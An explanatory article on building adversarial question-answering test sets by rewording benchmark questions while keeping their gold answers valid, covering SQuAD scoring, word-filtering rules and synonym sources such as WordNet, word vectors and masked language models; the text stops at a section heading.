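# Building adversarial question-answering test sets by perturbing benchmark questions while keeping their answers valid

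## What does it mean to change a question but keep its answer?

An adversarial question-answering test set is a collection of questions chosen or altered to expose mistakes that a model does not make on ordinary questions. Writing such questions from scratch is slow, because someone has to work out the answer to each one. So test builders often start from a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to compare models), change the wording of its questions, and score the model against the old answers. A deliberate change like this is called a perturbation. Perturbing a question takes little work, but the score is valid only if the old answer is still right.

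A benchmark item has a question, usually some material to answer it from, and a gold answer, the answer the benchmark counts as correct. In a multiple-choice benchmark, the material is a list of options. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, reproduce an item from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in subjects from the humanities to engineering. The question is which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others, and the gold answer is option D, "Hierarchy of needs". In extractive question answering, the material is a passage, and the answer is a span of text that the model copies from it.

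### SQuAD, with and without answers

Much of the early work on perturbed questions used the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to read paragraphs from Wikipedia, write up to five questions about each, and highlight the answers in the text. This produced 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 articles. Later work mostly uses version 1.1, which is almost the same size. A typical item pairs a paragraph about rain and snow with the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the gold answer is "gravity".

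The crowdworkers could not copy and paste from the paragraph and were instructed to use their own words, so the questions and passages differ in wording from the start. In a third of the 192 items that the researchers labelled by hand, the question used a synonym for wording in the answer sentence, such as "called" for "referred to". A model therefore has to handle some rewording even on the original benchmark, and swapping a word in a question may bring it closer to the passage's wording as easily as move it further away.

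Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in its passage, so a model can pick whichever span looks most related to the question without checking that the span answers it. To prevent this, *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 questions that the passage does not answer. Crowdworkers wrote these to resemble the answerable questions. Each had to concern the paragraph, which had to contain a tempting wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, and a worker asked "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The tempting wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which the paragraph does name, but the model should abstain. Half of the development set (5,945 of 11,873 questions) is unanswerable in this way. The gold answer for these questions is in effect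 "no answer", so a builder who rewords SQuAD 2.0 also has to preserve whether the passage answers each question.

### Exact match and F1

SQuAD comes with two scores. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is 1 if the model's answer is identical to any of the gold answers and 0 if it is not. F1 gives partial credit for shared words, whatever their order. Precision is the share of the model's words that occur in the gold answer, recall is the share of the gold answer's words that occur in the model's, and

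F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the gold answer is "monsoon trough" and the model answers "movement of the monsoon trough", a mismatch that Rajpurkar and colleagues found between two human answers. Exact match is 0. Without the article, the model's answer has four words, and two of them are in the gold answer, so precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/2. F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. If the model had answered "The monsoon trough", both scores would be 1. When a question has several gold answers, the model's F1 is its highest score against any of them, and the benchmark score is the average over all questions. On an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 1 and any other response scores 0 under both measures.

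F1 can give partial credit to wrong answers. If the gold answer is "Bald Eagle Protection Act" and the model answers "Migratory Bird Conservation Act", the shared word "Act" gives an F1 of 0.25. Exact match can reject correct answers, such as "93.5%" when the key has "93.5". This problem has got worse now that the systems under test are language models that phrase answers freely. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared both measures with human judgements of answers from eight language models on four other reading datasets. The average correlation was 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1.

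Kostić and colleagues ran 23 current models on unaltered SQuAD questions. Qwen3-235B, one of the largest, got 71.1% exact match, while the far smaller Llama 3.2 3B got 75.4%. The smaller model probably scored higher because it trims its answers closer to the gold span, not because it reads better. Rewording a question could shift the exact-match score in the same way, by changing how a model phrases an answer that is still correct.

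### The task, and how it goes wrong

An item consists of a question *q*, a passage *p* and a gold answer *a*. The task is to make an answer-preserving perturbation, which changes *q* into a new question *q′* whose correct answer given *p* is still *a*.

The definition is a special case of one in Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). Their adversary is a function that takes a passage, a question, an answer and optionally a model, and returns an altered passage, question and answer. They require that a human would judge the new answer correct for the new question and passage, and that the result be close to the original in some sense. They left the question unchanged and added a distracting sentence to the passage because "most edits to a sentence do actually change its meaning", a difficulty that anyone who rewords questions has to address.

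The model *f* returns an answer *f(p, q)*, and the benchmark score is the average of F1(*f(p, q)*, *a*) over all items. The perturbed score is the average of F1(*f(p, q′)*, *a*). The two scores differ only in replacing *q* with *q′*, so the builder can attribute a difference between them to the model only where *a* is also the answer to *q′*.

Take an invented passage: "The Ellwick bridge opened in 1902, the year the railway reached the town. Ida Brandt designed it and the town council paid for it. It closed to cars in 1988." The question is "When did the bridge open?" and the gold answer is "1902". Changing it to "In what year did the bridge open?" gives a valid item, one that is clear, answerable and correctly answered by the old key. Other edits do not:

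- "When did the bridge close?" has an answer in the passage, but the answer is now 1988.
- "When did the tunnel open?" has no answer in the passage.
- "When did the bridge change?" might refer to the opening or to the closure to cars, and a careful reader can't tell which.
- "Who funded the bridge?" is a faithful rewording of another question, "Who paid for the bridge?" But suppose the benchmark had "Ida Brandt" as the gold answer to that one. The key was wrong before anyone touched the wording, and the new item inherits the error.

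Inherited errors are not rare. Rajpurkar and colleagues either disagreed with the crowdworker's answer or found no unique answer in 6.1% of their hand-labelled sample. One of these items asks for "the main goal" of criminal punishment when the passage only calls something "a major goal". Rajpurkar and colleagues also found the reverse error in SQuAD 2.0, where 7 of the 100 supposedly unanswerable questions they checked had an answer. Ho and colleagues discarded 39 of their 200 sampled items because the gold answer was incorrect. A perturbed set will contain roughly as many faulty answer keys as its source benchmark, however careful the rewording.

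An invalid item also does more harm than random noise because it favors models that ignore part of the question. If the question is "When did the bridge close?" and the answer key wrongly says 1902, a model that correctly answers 1988 gets no credit, while one that returns 1902 by matching only "when" and "bridge" gets full marks.

### Same answer, different meaning

Keeping a question's answer is a weaker requirement than keeping its meaning. If a rewording preserves the meaning and the old answer was right, the answer carries over. But a question with a different meaning can also have the same answer. "When did the railway reach the town?" is a different question from "When did the bridge open?", and the answer to both is 1902. Anyone who checks only the answer key will accept one as a replacement for the other.

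Whether this matters depends on what the builder wants to conclude. The railway question is a valid item, and a model that gets it wrong has made a mistake. But a model that gets the bridge question right and the railway question wrong hasn't given contradictory answers, since the questions are different and the railway one may be harder. To show that wording alone caused the error, the builder must also keep the meaning the same. Researchers differ on how much must be preserved. Kostić and colleagues aim for rewordings that are true under the same conditions as the original, while *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the gold answer stay the same and that no information needed to reach it be removed.

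Whether two wordings mean the same thing can itself be hard to judge. The reworded version of the Maslow item replaces "Hierarchy of needs" with "Ladder of necessities". The individual words are fair synonyms, and the key is still D, but "hierarchy of needs" is the name of a theory, and a psychology student who knows the theory well might hesitate over the replacement.

### Two opposite faults in a model

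A model is oversensitive if it changes its answer when the meaning of the question has not changed. It is undersensitive if it keeps its answer when the meaning has changed and the answer should have changed too. (Jia and Liang's word for undersensitivity is "overstability".)

Answer-preserving perturbations test for oversensitivity. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) treats consistency under rewording as a core requirement for language systems, and lists studies in which models violate it on material ranging from SQuAD questions to maths problems. Testing for undersensitivity instead requires edits that deliberately change the answer. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) give an example from BERT, a language model they trained on SQuAD 2.0. When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack, the model correctly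 answered San Mateo with 98% probability. When they replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer", it still answered San Mateo, with 99% probability.

The fault persisted in larger models. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made small edits to 279 competition problems so that the original method no longer worked, and wrote new answers. One problem asks for the probability that three people picked at random from a round table of ten were sitting together. The answer is 1/12. The edited version also requires the second person picked to be sitting between the first and the third, which changes the answer to 1/36, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes still answered 1/12. The edited problems are also harder, so many failures on them are ordinary mistakes. The researchers read 20 errors by OpenAI's o1-mini and attributed about 40% to memorised solutions.

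In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) swapped a pivotal word in programming problems, such as "max" for "min", and ran the code that six 2025 models produced against the tests for the original problems. They counted a program as having reacted to the change if it failed those tests, and only 54% did. The true share is probably lower, because a program that is simply broken also fails them.

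A test set made only of answer-preserving perturbations cannot detect any of this, because a model that returned 1902 for every question about the bridge would look perfectly robust on it.

### With or without a model in the loop

A builder can make perturbations without looking at any model, by applying the same rule to every question and keeping whatever comes out. Or the builder can use model-guided search: try many perturbations of an item on a particular model and keep those that make it fail. Jia and Liang did both with their distracting sentences. Their AddOneSent method adds one human-approved sentence at random. AddSent tries all the approved sentences for an item, up to five, and keeps the one that draws the worst answer. AddAny drops the requirement of grammar and searches over strings of words, sometimes with thousands of queries for one item. Here is how the F1 scores fell for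 BiDAF Ensemble, a reading system of the time, and for people:

| | BiDAF Ensemble | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Original items | 80.0 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | 46.9 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | 34.2 | 79.5 |
| AddAny | 2.7 | not tested |

In the human column, scores fall by 3.4 points when the sentence is random and by 13.1 when the method keeps the worst of several tries, mostly because anyone who answers the same question several times will eventually make a mistake. A score from model-guided search is also a worst case, and it is partly specific to the target model. The AddAny items that brought BiDAF Ensemble down to 2.7 left Match-LSTM at 48.8.

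Search also selects items without checking that they are valid. Welbl and colleagues read 100 successful attacks from each of their two methods and found that the original answer was still correct for 15% of the questions with an ordinary word swapped and 5% of those with a name swapped. The model was right to keep its answer in these cases, but the search counted them as failures. A search for oversensitivity has the opposite problem. Any edit that accidentally changes the correct answer will make a good model appear to fail, so the search will keep it.

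## Which words in a question may be changed?

A candidate word is a word in the question that the method may replace. Builders choose the candidates before they look for synonyms, and this choice removes a good deal of risk, since a method that never replaces "1902" can't turn it into the wrong year. The usual procedure splits the question into words, labels each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on), identifies the names, and then excludes stop words, numbers and proper nouns. Stop words are very common words such as "the" and "at", which software takes from a ready-made list. The remaining words are the candidates, and some methods then rank them by how strongly each affects a particular model's answer.

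Few methods apply every filter. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) surveyed word-level methods in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* and found that some forbid only the replacement of stop words, while others allow only nouns, verbs, adjectives and sometimes adverbs to change.

### One question through the filters

For the earlier invented passage about the Ellwick bridge, the question "What reached the town when the Ellwick bridge opened in 1902?" has the gold answer "the railway".

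| Word | Part of speech | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What | question word | out: stop word |
| reached | verb | candidate |
| the | article | out: stop word |
| town | noun | candidate |
| when | question word, here a conjunction | out: stop word |
| the | article | out: stop word |
| Ellwick | proper noun | out: name |
| bridge | noun | candidate |
| opened | verb | candidate |
| in | preposition | out: stop word |
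| 1902 | number | out: number |

Four of the eleven words remain candidates for replacement. Most of the others clearly should not be changed. Replacing "when" with "before" produces a question that the passage no longer answers. Replacing "Ellwick" with another name makes the question about a different bridge, and replacing 1902 with 1903 makes it assume something false. Not every replacement for the four candidates is safe, but each word probably has at least one that is.

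The filters do worse on a SQuAD question used as an example in *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018): "Who did Kubiak take the place of after Super Bowl XXIV?" The stop-word list removes "who", "did", "the", "of" and "after", and the name filter removes "Kubiak" and "Super Bowl XXIV". That leaves "take" and "place", which are part of the same idiom, and changing either one alone breaks it ("take the location of"). A person would write "Who did Kubiak replace", but a method that changes one word at a time has no suitable word left to change.

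### Stop words

Stop words mostly serve a grammatical role and have few synonyms, which is the argument for leaving them unchanged. But stop-word lists suit questions poorly because they come from information retrieval, where software discards common words that are little help in identifying a document's topic. The list in NLTK, a widely used Python toolkit for processing language, includes "not", "who", "before" and "after", any of which can determine the right answer.

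If a method substitutes words, having a word such as "after" on its stop word list is mostly harmless, because listed words can't change. The test just won't show whether the model can handle "following" in place of "after". Omissions from the list do more damage. *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages* (Nothman, Qin and Yurchak, 2018) compared 52 popular English lists and found oddities such as the inclusion of "hasn't" without "hadn't". A method using such a list would protect "hasn't" but could change "hadn't". The same fault can occur when software splits "hadn't" into "had" and "n't", because a list of whole words won't catch "n't".

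Deleting stop words can change what a question means. Chokshi (2026), in *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, shortens prompts by deleting the stop words on NLTK's list, but first removes negations and question words from the list because losing "not" or "why" would change what the prompt asks. The method can still delete "before" and "after". *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) gives an example in which other prepositions matter too. In one sentence Cinderella looks *for* a slipper hidden *in* the castle, and in another she looks *at* a slipper hidden *by* it. Without stop words, both become "Cinderella looked slipper hidden castle". A builder who strips stop words before comparing a reworded question with the original would therefore miss some changes of meaning.

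Mudrakarta and colleagues ran the best-known deletion experiment in 2018, on Neural Programmer, a system that answers questions about Wikipedia tables. It turns each question into a short program of operations on rows and columns. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered an operation called "next". When they deleted "at", the system picked a different operation and gave a wrong answer. They then deleted stop words from all the questions the system had answered correctly. Accuracy fell from 33.5% to 28.5%, a loss of about 15% of its correct answers.

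The researchers picked their stop words by hand instead of using NLTK's list, because that list includes "after", which matters in questions like "who ranked right after turkey?". But their own list includes "only", and removing it from "which nations won only gold medals" changes the question. Some of the five points lost may therefore come from changes in what the questions meant rather than from a weakness in the system. The researchers also deleted words only from questions the system had answered correctly, so deletion could only lower the score. The result is better evidence about one fragile system from 2018 than about stop words in general.

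Language models don't ignore these words either. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) deleted stop words from MMLU questions and tested four small models from 2023 and 2024. The accuracy of Llama-3-8B fell from 43.0% to 36.5%, and the other three models lost between 3.0 and 6.4 points. Since guessing among four options scores 25%, Llama-3-8B lost more than a third of its margin over chance. Some of that loss must again come from changed answers, because a question that has lost its "not" has a different answer. Deleting only "a", "an" and "the", which rarely affect an answer, lowered the model's score to 41.5%. Deleting all stop words and punctuation lowered it to 35.1%, but the model scored 40.3% when GPT-4o was told to delete them only where the meaning would survive. The models seem oversensitive to missing function words, but by a few points at most.

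### Names and numbers

A name in a factual question usually identifies what the question is about, and a number often picks out the event or quantity. Neither has many synonyms. *DuQM* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives evidence for treating them separately from ordinary nouns. It is a set of paired Chinese search-engine questions for testing whether models can tell if two questions mean the same. In 1,116 pairs the questions differ in a number, such as a blood pressure of 130/100 or 120/100, and in 1,360 they differ in the name of a place, organisation, person or product. All of these pairs count as different questions. Of the pairs that differ in an ordinary noun, 702 count as different, and 405 that use a synonym ("Chinese gooseberry" and "kiwi") count as the same. Zhu and colleagues chose the pairs to fit these categories, so the counts don't measure how often a random swap is safe,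 but the pairs do show that whether an ordinary noun can be safely changed depends on the substitute.

The software that finds names makes mistakes. Capital letters are a strong clue to a name, so it could easily mistake the lowercase "turkey" in the medal-table question for the bird, and a synonym method might then replace it with "fowl". The software can also miss multi-word names. If it recognises "Kubiak" but not "Super Bowl", then "super" and "bowl" look like an ordinary adjective and noun. Even an article can be part of a name, which is why Chokshi protects the whole of "The Hague" from deletion.

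Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, found that earlier attacks changed words inside names. One attack, BAE, turned the film title "Stupid Teenagers Must Die" into "Stupid Teenagers I Died". Their own method, LLM-Attack, was an early one to use a language model to generate synonyms. It targets sentiment classifiers for reviews, but its filters would also work for question-answering systems. It uses a name recogniser from the spaCy toolkit to find names and skips every word inside them. It also adds pronouns to the stop-word list, because replacements for them tend to be ungrammatical; BAE had changed "I love sci-fi" to "Me enjoys sci-fi". In reading comprehension, replacing a pronoun can also change whom the question is about. If "he" becomes "she" in "What did he design?", the pronoun may refer to someone else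 or to nobody.

Names matter less in a self-contained arithmetic problem. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) gives one in which John buys 4 apples at $3 each and 2 oranges at $5 each. The answer is $22 whatever the buyer's name is, so a blanket ban on changing names would rule out a safe and useful edit. Thakur and colleagues change every mention of a name together, because a later sentence may refer back to it. The problem ends with the question of how much "he" spends, so a builder who renames John Maria also has to change the pronoun.

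Changing any of the numbers in that problem, however, changes the total. Some rewordings are safe ("half an hour" for "30 minutes"), but they need a rule for converting units rather than a thesaurus. A filter that looks for digits can miss ordinal words such as "second", and their meaning often depends on the words around them. In another item from Thakur and colleagues, four books stand on a shelf, and the third is 5 mm thinner than the second. Their software treated the ordinals as replaceable names and produced "The following book is 5 mm less thick than the next book". The intended total is still 188 mm, but a reader could well take "the next book" to be the fourth one, which would make the total 200 mm.

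### Parts of speech

Even among ordinary words, some kinds are riskier to change than others. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists many kinds of edit and the effect each should have on a model's output. Replacing a word with a synonym should leave the answer unchanged. Replacing the subject of a question with an unrelated noun, or a comparative word with its opposite, should change it. A cautious builder might therefore leave nouns and comparatives alone. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) takes a similar approach to rewording the instructions for models that grade texts. It changes only verbs and adjectives, and excludes a list of keywords.

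A rule that allows changes only to verbs and adjectives would let "reached" and "opened" be changed in the Ellwick question. It would allow no changes in "What is the capital of France?", where the only verb is a stop word. The rule also depends on correct part-of-speech labels, and many English words can belong to more than one class. "Place" is a noun in "take the place of" and a verb in "place the book on the shelf". Chokshi's pipeline has an extreme setting that keeps little besides nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers, but it sometimes keeps words such as "wondering" from polite phrases that a person would have cut.

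### Ranking the remaining words

If several candidates are left, a builder can change all of them, pick at random, or start with the word that matters most to the model under test. Ranking keeps the edit small, because an influential word is more likely to change the answer on its own. The simplest way to measure influence is to delete each word in turn. For a question *q*, a passage *p* and an answer *a*, the importance of the *i*-th word is

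*I*ᵢ = log P(*a* | *q*, *p*) − log P(*a* | *q* without word *i*, *p*),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the answer. Suppose a model gives "the railway" a probability of 0.90 on the full Ellwick question, 0.30 without "reached", 0.80 without "bridge", 0.85 without "town" and 0.88 without "opened". With natural logarithms, the scores are 1.10, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02, so the method would try to replace "reached" first.

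LLM-Attack does much the same, but replaces the word with a placeholder and subtracts the probabilities directly. Other methods use gradients, which measure how quickly the model's output changes as the numbers representing a word change. Gradients take less computation but require access to the model's internals. Roth and colleagues cite a comparison in which the deletion, placeholder and gradient methods performed about equally well.

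Mudrakarta and colleagues used a more careful version called integrated gradients. It starts from an empty question, moves in small steps towards the real one, and adds up each word's gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

Here *x* is the real question, *x*′ is the empty one, and F is the model's probability for the answer. The scores of all the words add up to F(*x*) − F(*x*′).

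*Deceiving Question-Answering Models* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) introduced QA-Attack, which ranks words in the passage by combining deletion with attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each word while processing the others. It averages the attention weights across the model, puts the deletion and attention scores on a common scale, adds them, and replaces the five highest-ranked words. On SQuAD 1.1, this cut the T5 model's F1 score from 88.9 to 4.7. Because QA-Attack never edits the question, the drop doesn't measure the effect of rewording questions.

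It isn't a clean measure of robustness either. For a question about who ruled the Duchy of Normandy, QA-Attack changed "Richard I of Normandy" in the passage to "William I of Normandy", and the model answered William I. Li and colleagues present this as a successful attack, although William I is the correct answer according to the altered passage. A filter that protects proper nouns would have blocked this edit. One that protects stop words would have blocked many others, since 36% of the words that QA-Attack replaced on SQuAD were pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions and similar words. The Cinderella sentences are a good reason to doubt Li and colleagues' suggestion that changing such words may do little harm because they carry little meaning.

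The Normandy case illustrates a general weakness of ranking words by importance. An importance score measures how much a word affects the model's output, and if the model reads well, the highest-scoring words are the ones that determine the answer. Careless substitutions for these words are also the most likely to make the item invalid. Changing a low-scoring word can be just as informative. Mudrakarta and colleagues asked a system that answers questions about images how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, and it correctly answered "very". The word "symmetrical" had hardly any influence, and when they replaced it with "spherical", the answer was still "very". A method that only tries high-ranking words would miss this kind of undersensitivity.

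Ranking candidates, like any model-guided search, depends on one model, so picking them at random is fairer for a test set that will compare many models.

### The price of strict filters

Every filter leaves fewer words to change. Wang and colleagues measured the combined effect when they applied LLM-Attack's restrictions to two older methods, TextFooler and BAE. These are the success rates against a BERT classifier, first with each method's original settings and then with the added restrictions:

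| | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, original | 89.8% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| TextFooler, restricted | 31.4% | 76.0% | 66.2% |
| BAE, original | 59.2% | 67.5% | 58.8% |
| BAE, restricted | 16.2% | 36.4% | 21.4% |

The restrictions also limit which substitutes the methods may use, so the candidate filters account for only part of the drop. For TextFooler, the drop was largest on the short reviews, which average 22 words, compared with 280 for the long ones. Questions are usually even shorter, so the drop may be large for them too.

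Some questions have no candidate words. Leaving these questions unchanged in the test set makes the measured drop in score smaller. Suppose the method can change 60% of the questions, and a model's score on those falls by 10 points. Across the whole set, the score falls by only 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. A stricter filter would leave more questions unchanged, which would make the same model look more robust. Dropping the unchanged questions avoids this, as long as the builder also recalculates the original score on the questions that remain.

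But the remaining questions are not a fair sample of the benchmark. Short questions full of names and dates, such as "When did Ida Brandt die?", have few or no words that can be swapped, while long questions about causes and processes have plenty. A test of synonym swaps on SQuAD will therefore include proportionally more questions about explanations and fewer about sports results. Methods that apply an edit only where a question has the right features have the same problem. Thakur and colleagues ended up with between 3 and 92 usable versions of each problem, and a model has far more chances to fail on a problem with 92 versions. A builder can at least show the imbalance by reporting how many questions of each type the method changed.

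Strict filters are still worth using for most test sets, because a smaller test is better than one with invalid items, but they don't guarantee validity. Wang and colleagues ran LLM-Attack, TextFooler and BAE under the same restrictions and had two people judge the successful attacks. The judges agreed with the original label for 89.1% of LLM-Attack's examples, close to the 90.2% for unaltered reviews, but for only 78.3% of TextFooler's and 77.2% of BAE's. All three methods had to leave the same kinds of word unchanged, so most of the gap probably comes from the substitutes they used.

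## What can safely replace a chosen word?

A substitute is safe if it means the same as the original word in that question. A list of synonyms doesn't guarantee this, because two words are usually synonyms in only some of their senses. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Word Senses and WordNet* that "large" can replace "big" in "How big is that plane?" but not in "big sister", where "big" means older. Older methods find substitutes using a thesaurus, numerical representations of words, or a model that fills in blanks. Newer ones use a large language model.

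### WordNet

WordNet is a database that groups English nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into synsets, which are sets of near-synonyms that share one definition, or gloss. A word with several senses belongs to several synsets. The noun "bass" has eight senses, including a low singing voice, a musical instrument and more than one kind of fish.

The simplest way to use WordNet is to pool the synonyms from all of a word's synsets, but this ignores which sense the word has in the sentence. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and the only synonym in that synset is "commend". "Recommend" can also mean to push for something, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home, and the synonyms for that sense are "urge"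 and "advocate". Pooling the synonyms for both senses could produce "I highly urge it".

To see how often this happens, Chiang and Lee examined PWWS, an attack that takes substitutes from WordNet without filtering them. They used 4,140 news items that PWWS had altered until a BERT classifier put them under the wrong topic. PWWS had replaced 20.2% of the 26,600 swapped words with a synonym in the right sense, 75.4% with a synonym from another sense, and about 3.8% with another form of the same word, such as a noun for a verb. In one item "Around the world" became "Around the cosmos", and a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood now analysed "his lineage". A fuller breakdown, with an extra category for unrelated words, gives similar results for four classifiers, with about 16% of substitutes in the right sense and between 70% and 75% in another.

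These swaps all come from successful attacks, and model-guided search tends to select invalid edits, so a builder who picked WordNet synonyms at random might make somewhat fewer of them.

### Choosing the sense first

The obvious remedy is word-sense disambiguation, which means working out the sense of a word from its context before looking up synonyms. A classic method is the one Michael Lesk introduced in 1986. In its simplified form, it counts the words that the context shares with each sense's gloss and example sentences, ignoring stop words, and picks the sense with the most:

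chosen sense = the *s* that maximises |context ∩ (gloss and examples of *s*)|

If no sense shares any words with the context, the method falls back on the word's most frequent sense.

Jurafsky and Martin work through a sentence about a bank that guarantees deposits and invests in mortgage securities:

| Sense of "bank" | Gloss in WordNet | Shared words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | "a financial institution that accepts deposits and channels the money into lending activities" | deposits, mortgage | 2 |
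| Riverside | "sloping land (especially the slope beside a body of water)" | none | 0 |

"Deposits" comes from the gloss and "mortgage" from an example sentence about a home loan. The method correctly picks the lender.

Lesk can easily pick the wrong sense, though. In the question "How much money did the town spend to stop the bank eroding?", the word "money" matches the lender's gloss and nothing matches the riverside entry, so Lesk picks the lender by 1 to 0. "When did the bank close?" matches neither entry, so Lesk defaults to the most frequent sense. Questions are short, so such cases are probably common. In extractive question answering, a builder can add words from the passage to the context that Lesk compares with the entries. QADS, a set of SQuAD 2.0 questions rewritten with synonyms, used Lesk to choose senses.

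Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) report in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* that specialised systems stayed at scores of about 79% to 83% for years, while the best language model now picks the right WordNet sense 95.6% of the time when given the list of senses. A builder can so have a model choose the sense and take synonyms only from that sense's synset, which should prevent most errors like "urge".

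Some of WordNet's sense distinctions are too fine even for experts. When three lexicographers labelled the hardest cases, their agreement was only 0.537 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Merging similar senses raised both their agreement and the models' accuracy. Chiang and Lee assigned senses automatically with NLTK, whose built-in disambiguator is a version of Lesk. Some of their labels must be wrong, and some swaps between closely related senses must be harmless. Their figure of 75.4% is therefore a rough estimate, although swaps like "lineage" for "blood" leave little doubt that the problem is real.

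### Word vectors

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. Software computes it from the contexts in which the word appears, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two word vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To find substitutes, a method takes the words whose vectors are closest to the original word's.

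Opposites, like synonyms, appear in similar contexts. In GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, the nearest neighbours of "east" are "west", "north" and "south", and those of "expensive" include "cheaper". Substituting any of these could change the answer to a question.

*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) repairs word vectors by adjusting them to reduce a total penalty, using lists of known synonyms and antonyms. Each pair of antonyms adds max(0, cos(*u*, *v*)), which falls to zero once their vectors are at right angles. The penalty for each pair of synonyms is 1 − cos(*u*, *v*), which is zero only when their vectors point the same way. A third term keeps words near their original neighbours. This takes less than two minutes on a laptop.

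Counter-fitting removes most opposites from a word's neighbours, but the remaining neighbours aren't always synonyms. The new neighbours of "east" are "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly", which can rarely replace it in a sentence. The new neighbours of "British" include "London" and "BBC".

Counter-fitting does not separate a word's senses either, since each word still has a single vector, a weakness that Roth and colleagues also note. Chiang and Lee show the neighbours of words in a headline about spaceflight, "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date". The neighbours of "sets" include "determines", but also "gambling" and "toys", and those of "private" include "soldier". TextFooler, which uses these vectors, rewrote the phrase as "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline".

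### Masked language models

A masked language model, such as BERT, learns to predict missing words from the surrounding text. A method can hide the chosen word and take the model's top predictions for the gap, or leave the word visible and take the model's predictions for that position. Chiang and Lee call the second approach reconstruction.

Either way, the suggestions depend on the sentence, and Roth and colleagues judged that this usually makes them better than neighbours from word vectors. But a word can fit the sentence without meaning the same as the original. If "open" is hidden in "When did the bridge open?", then "close" and "collapse" fit just as well, and both change the question. In the spaceflight headline, BERT's suggestions for "private" when the word is hidden include "google", "ukrainian" and "facebook". When the word is visible, they include "personal" and "independent",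 but also "public".

Masked models can miss good substitutes too. *Unsupervised Lexical Substitution with Decontextualised Embeddings* (2022) reports that they predict rare words poorly. It also reports that when they replace "increase" in "an increase in", the "an" biases them towards words that begin with a vowel sound, so they can miss "hike" and "boost".

Chiang and Lee compared the vector and masked-model methods on words that TextFooler had changed in the news items. They took 30 suggestions per word from each method and sorted them using WordNet. These are the average numbers of each kind:

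| | Counter-fitted vectors | BERT, word hidden | BERT, word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym, right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonym, other sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Antonym | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Other form of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| Anything else | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

An average of 0.22 means that at most 22 lists in 100 contain a synonym in the right sense. When BERT is used with the word hidden, at most 8 in 100 do.

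### How good a standard is WordNet?

The large "anything else" row holds every word that WordNet doesn't list as a synonym, an antonym or another form of the original, and some of those words would fit. For example, with "sets" visible in the spaceflight headline, BERT produced "announces", which is reasonable for a launch date.

In *SWORDS*, Lee, Donahue and colleagues (2021) gathered about 61 possible substitutes for each of 1,132 words in context, using Roget's Thesaurus and an older collection of substitutes that people had written from memory. They asked up to ten people per substitute whether they would use it if they were the author. On average, only 4.1 of the 61 got a yes from more than half of the raters. Of these acceptable substitutes, 21.5% were not in the thesaurus, so counting only listed synonyms misses good words, but raters also rejected most of the synonyms that were listed.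 For "straightforward" in "straightforward honesty", they accepted "sincere" and "frank", while the thesaurus also offered "elementary" and "easy".

People's suggestions weren't reliable either. The raters rejected 75.7% of the substitutes that others had produced from memory, including "bit" for "lot" in "a lot of work". Some of these rejections must reflect style, since a writer can dislike a word that preserves the meaning.

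Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025), in *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution*, argue that a good substitute must suit its context and need not be a strict synonym. That makes sense for a writing aid. In a test question, however, an awkward, accurate synonym, such as "commend" in "I highly commend it", does less harm than a near-synonym that reads well but changes the answer.

### Why automatic filters miss bad substitutes

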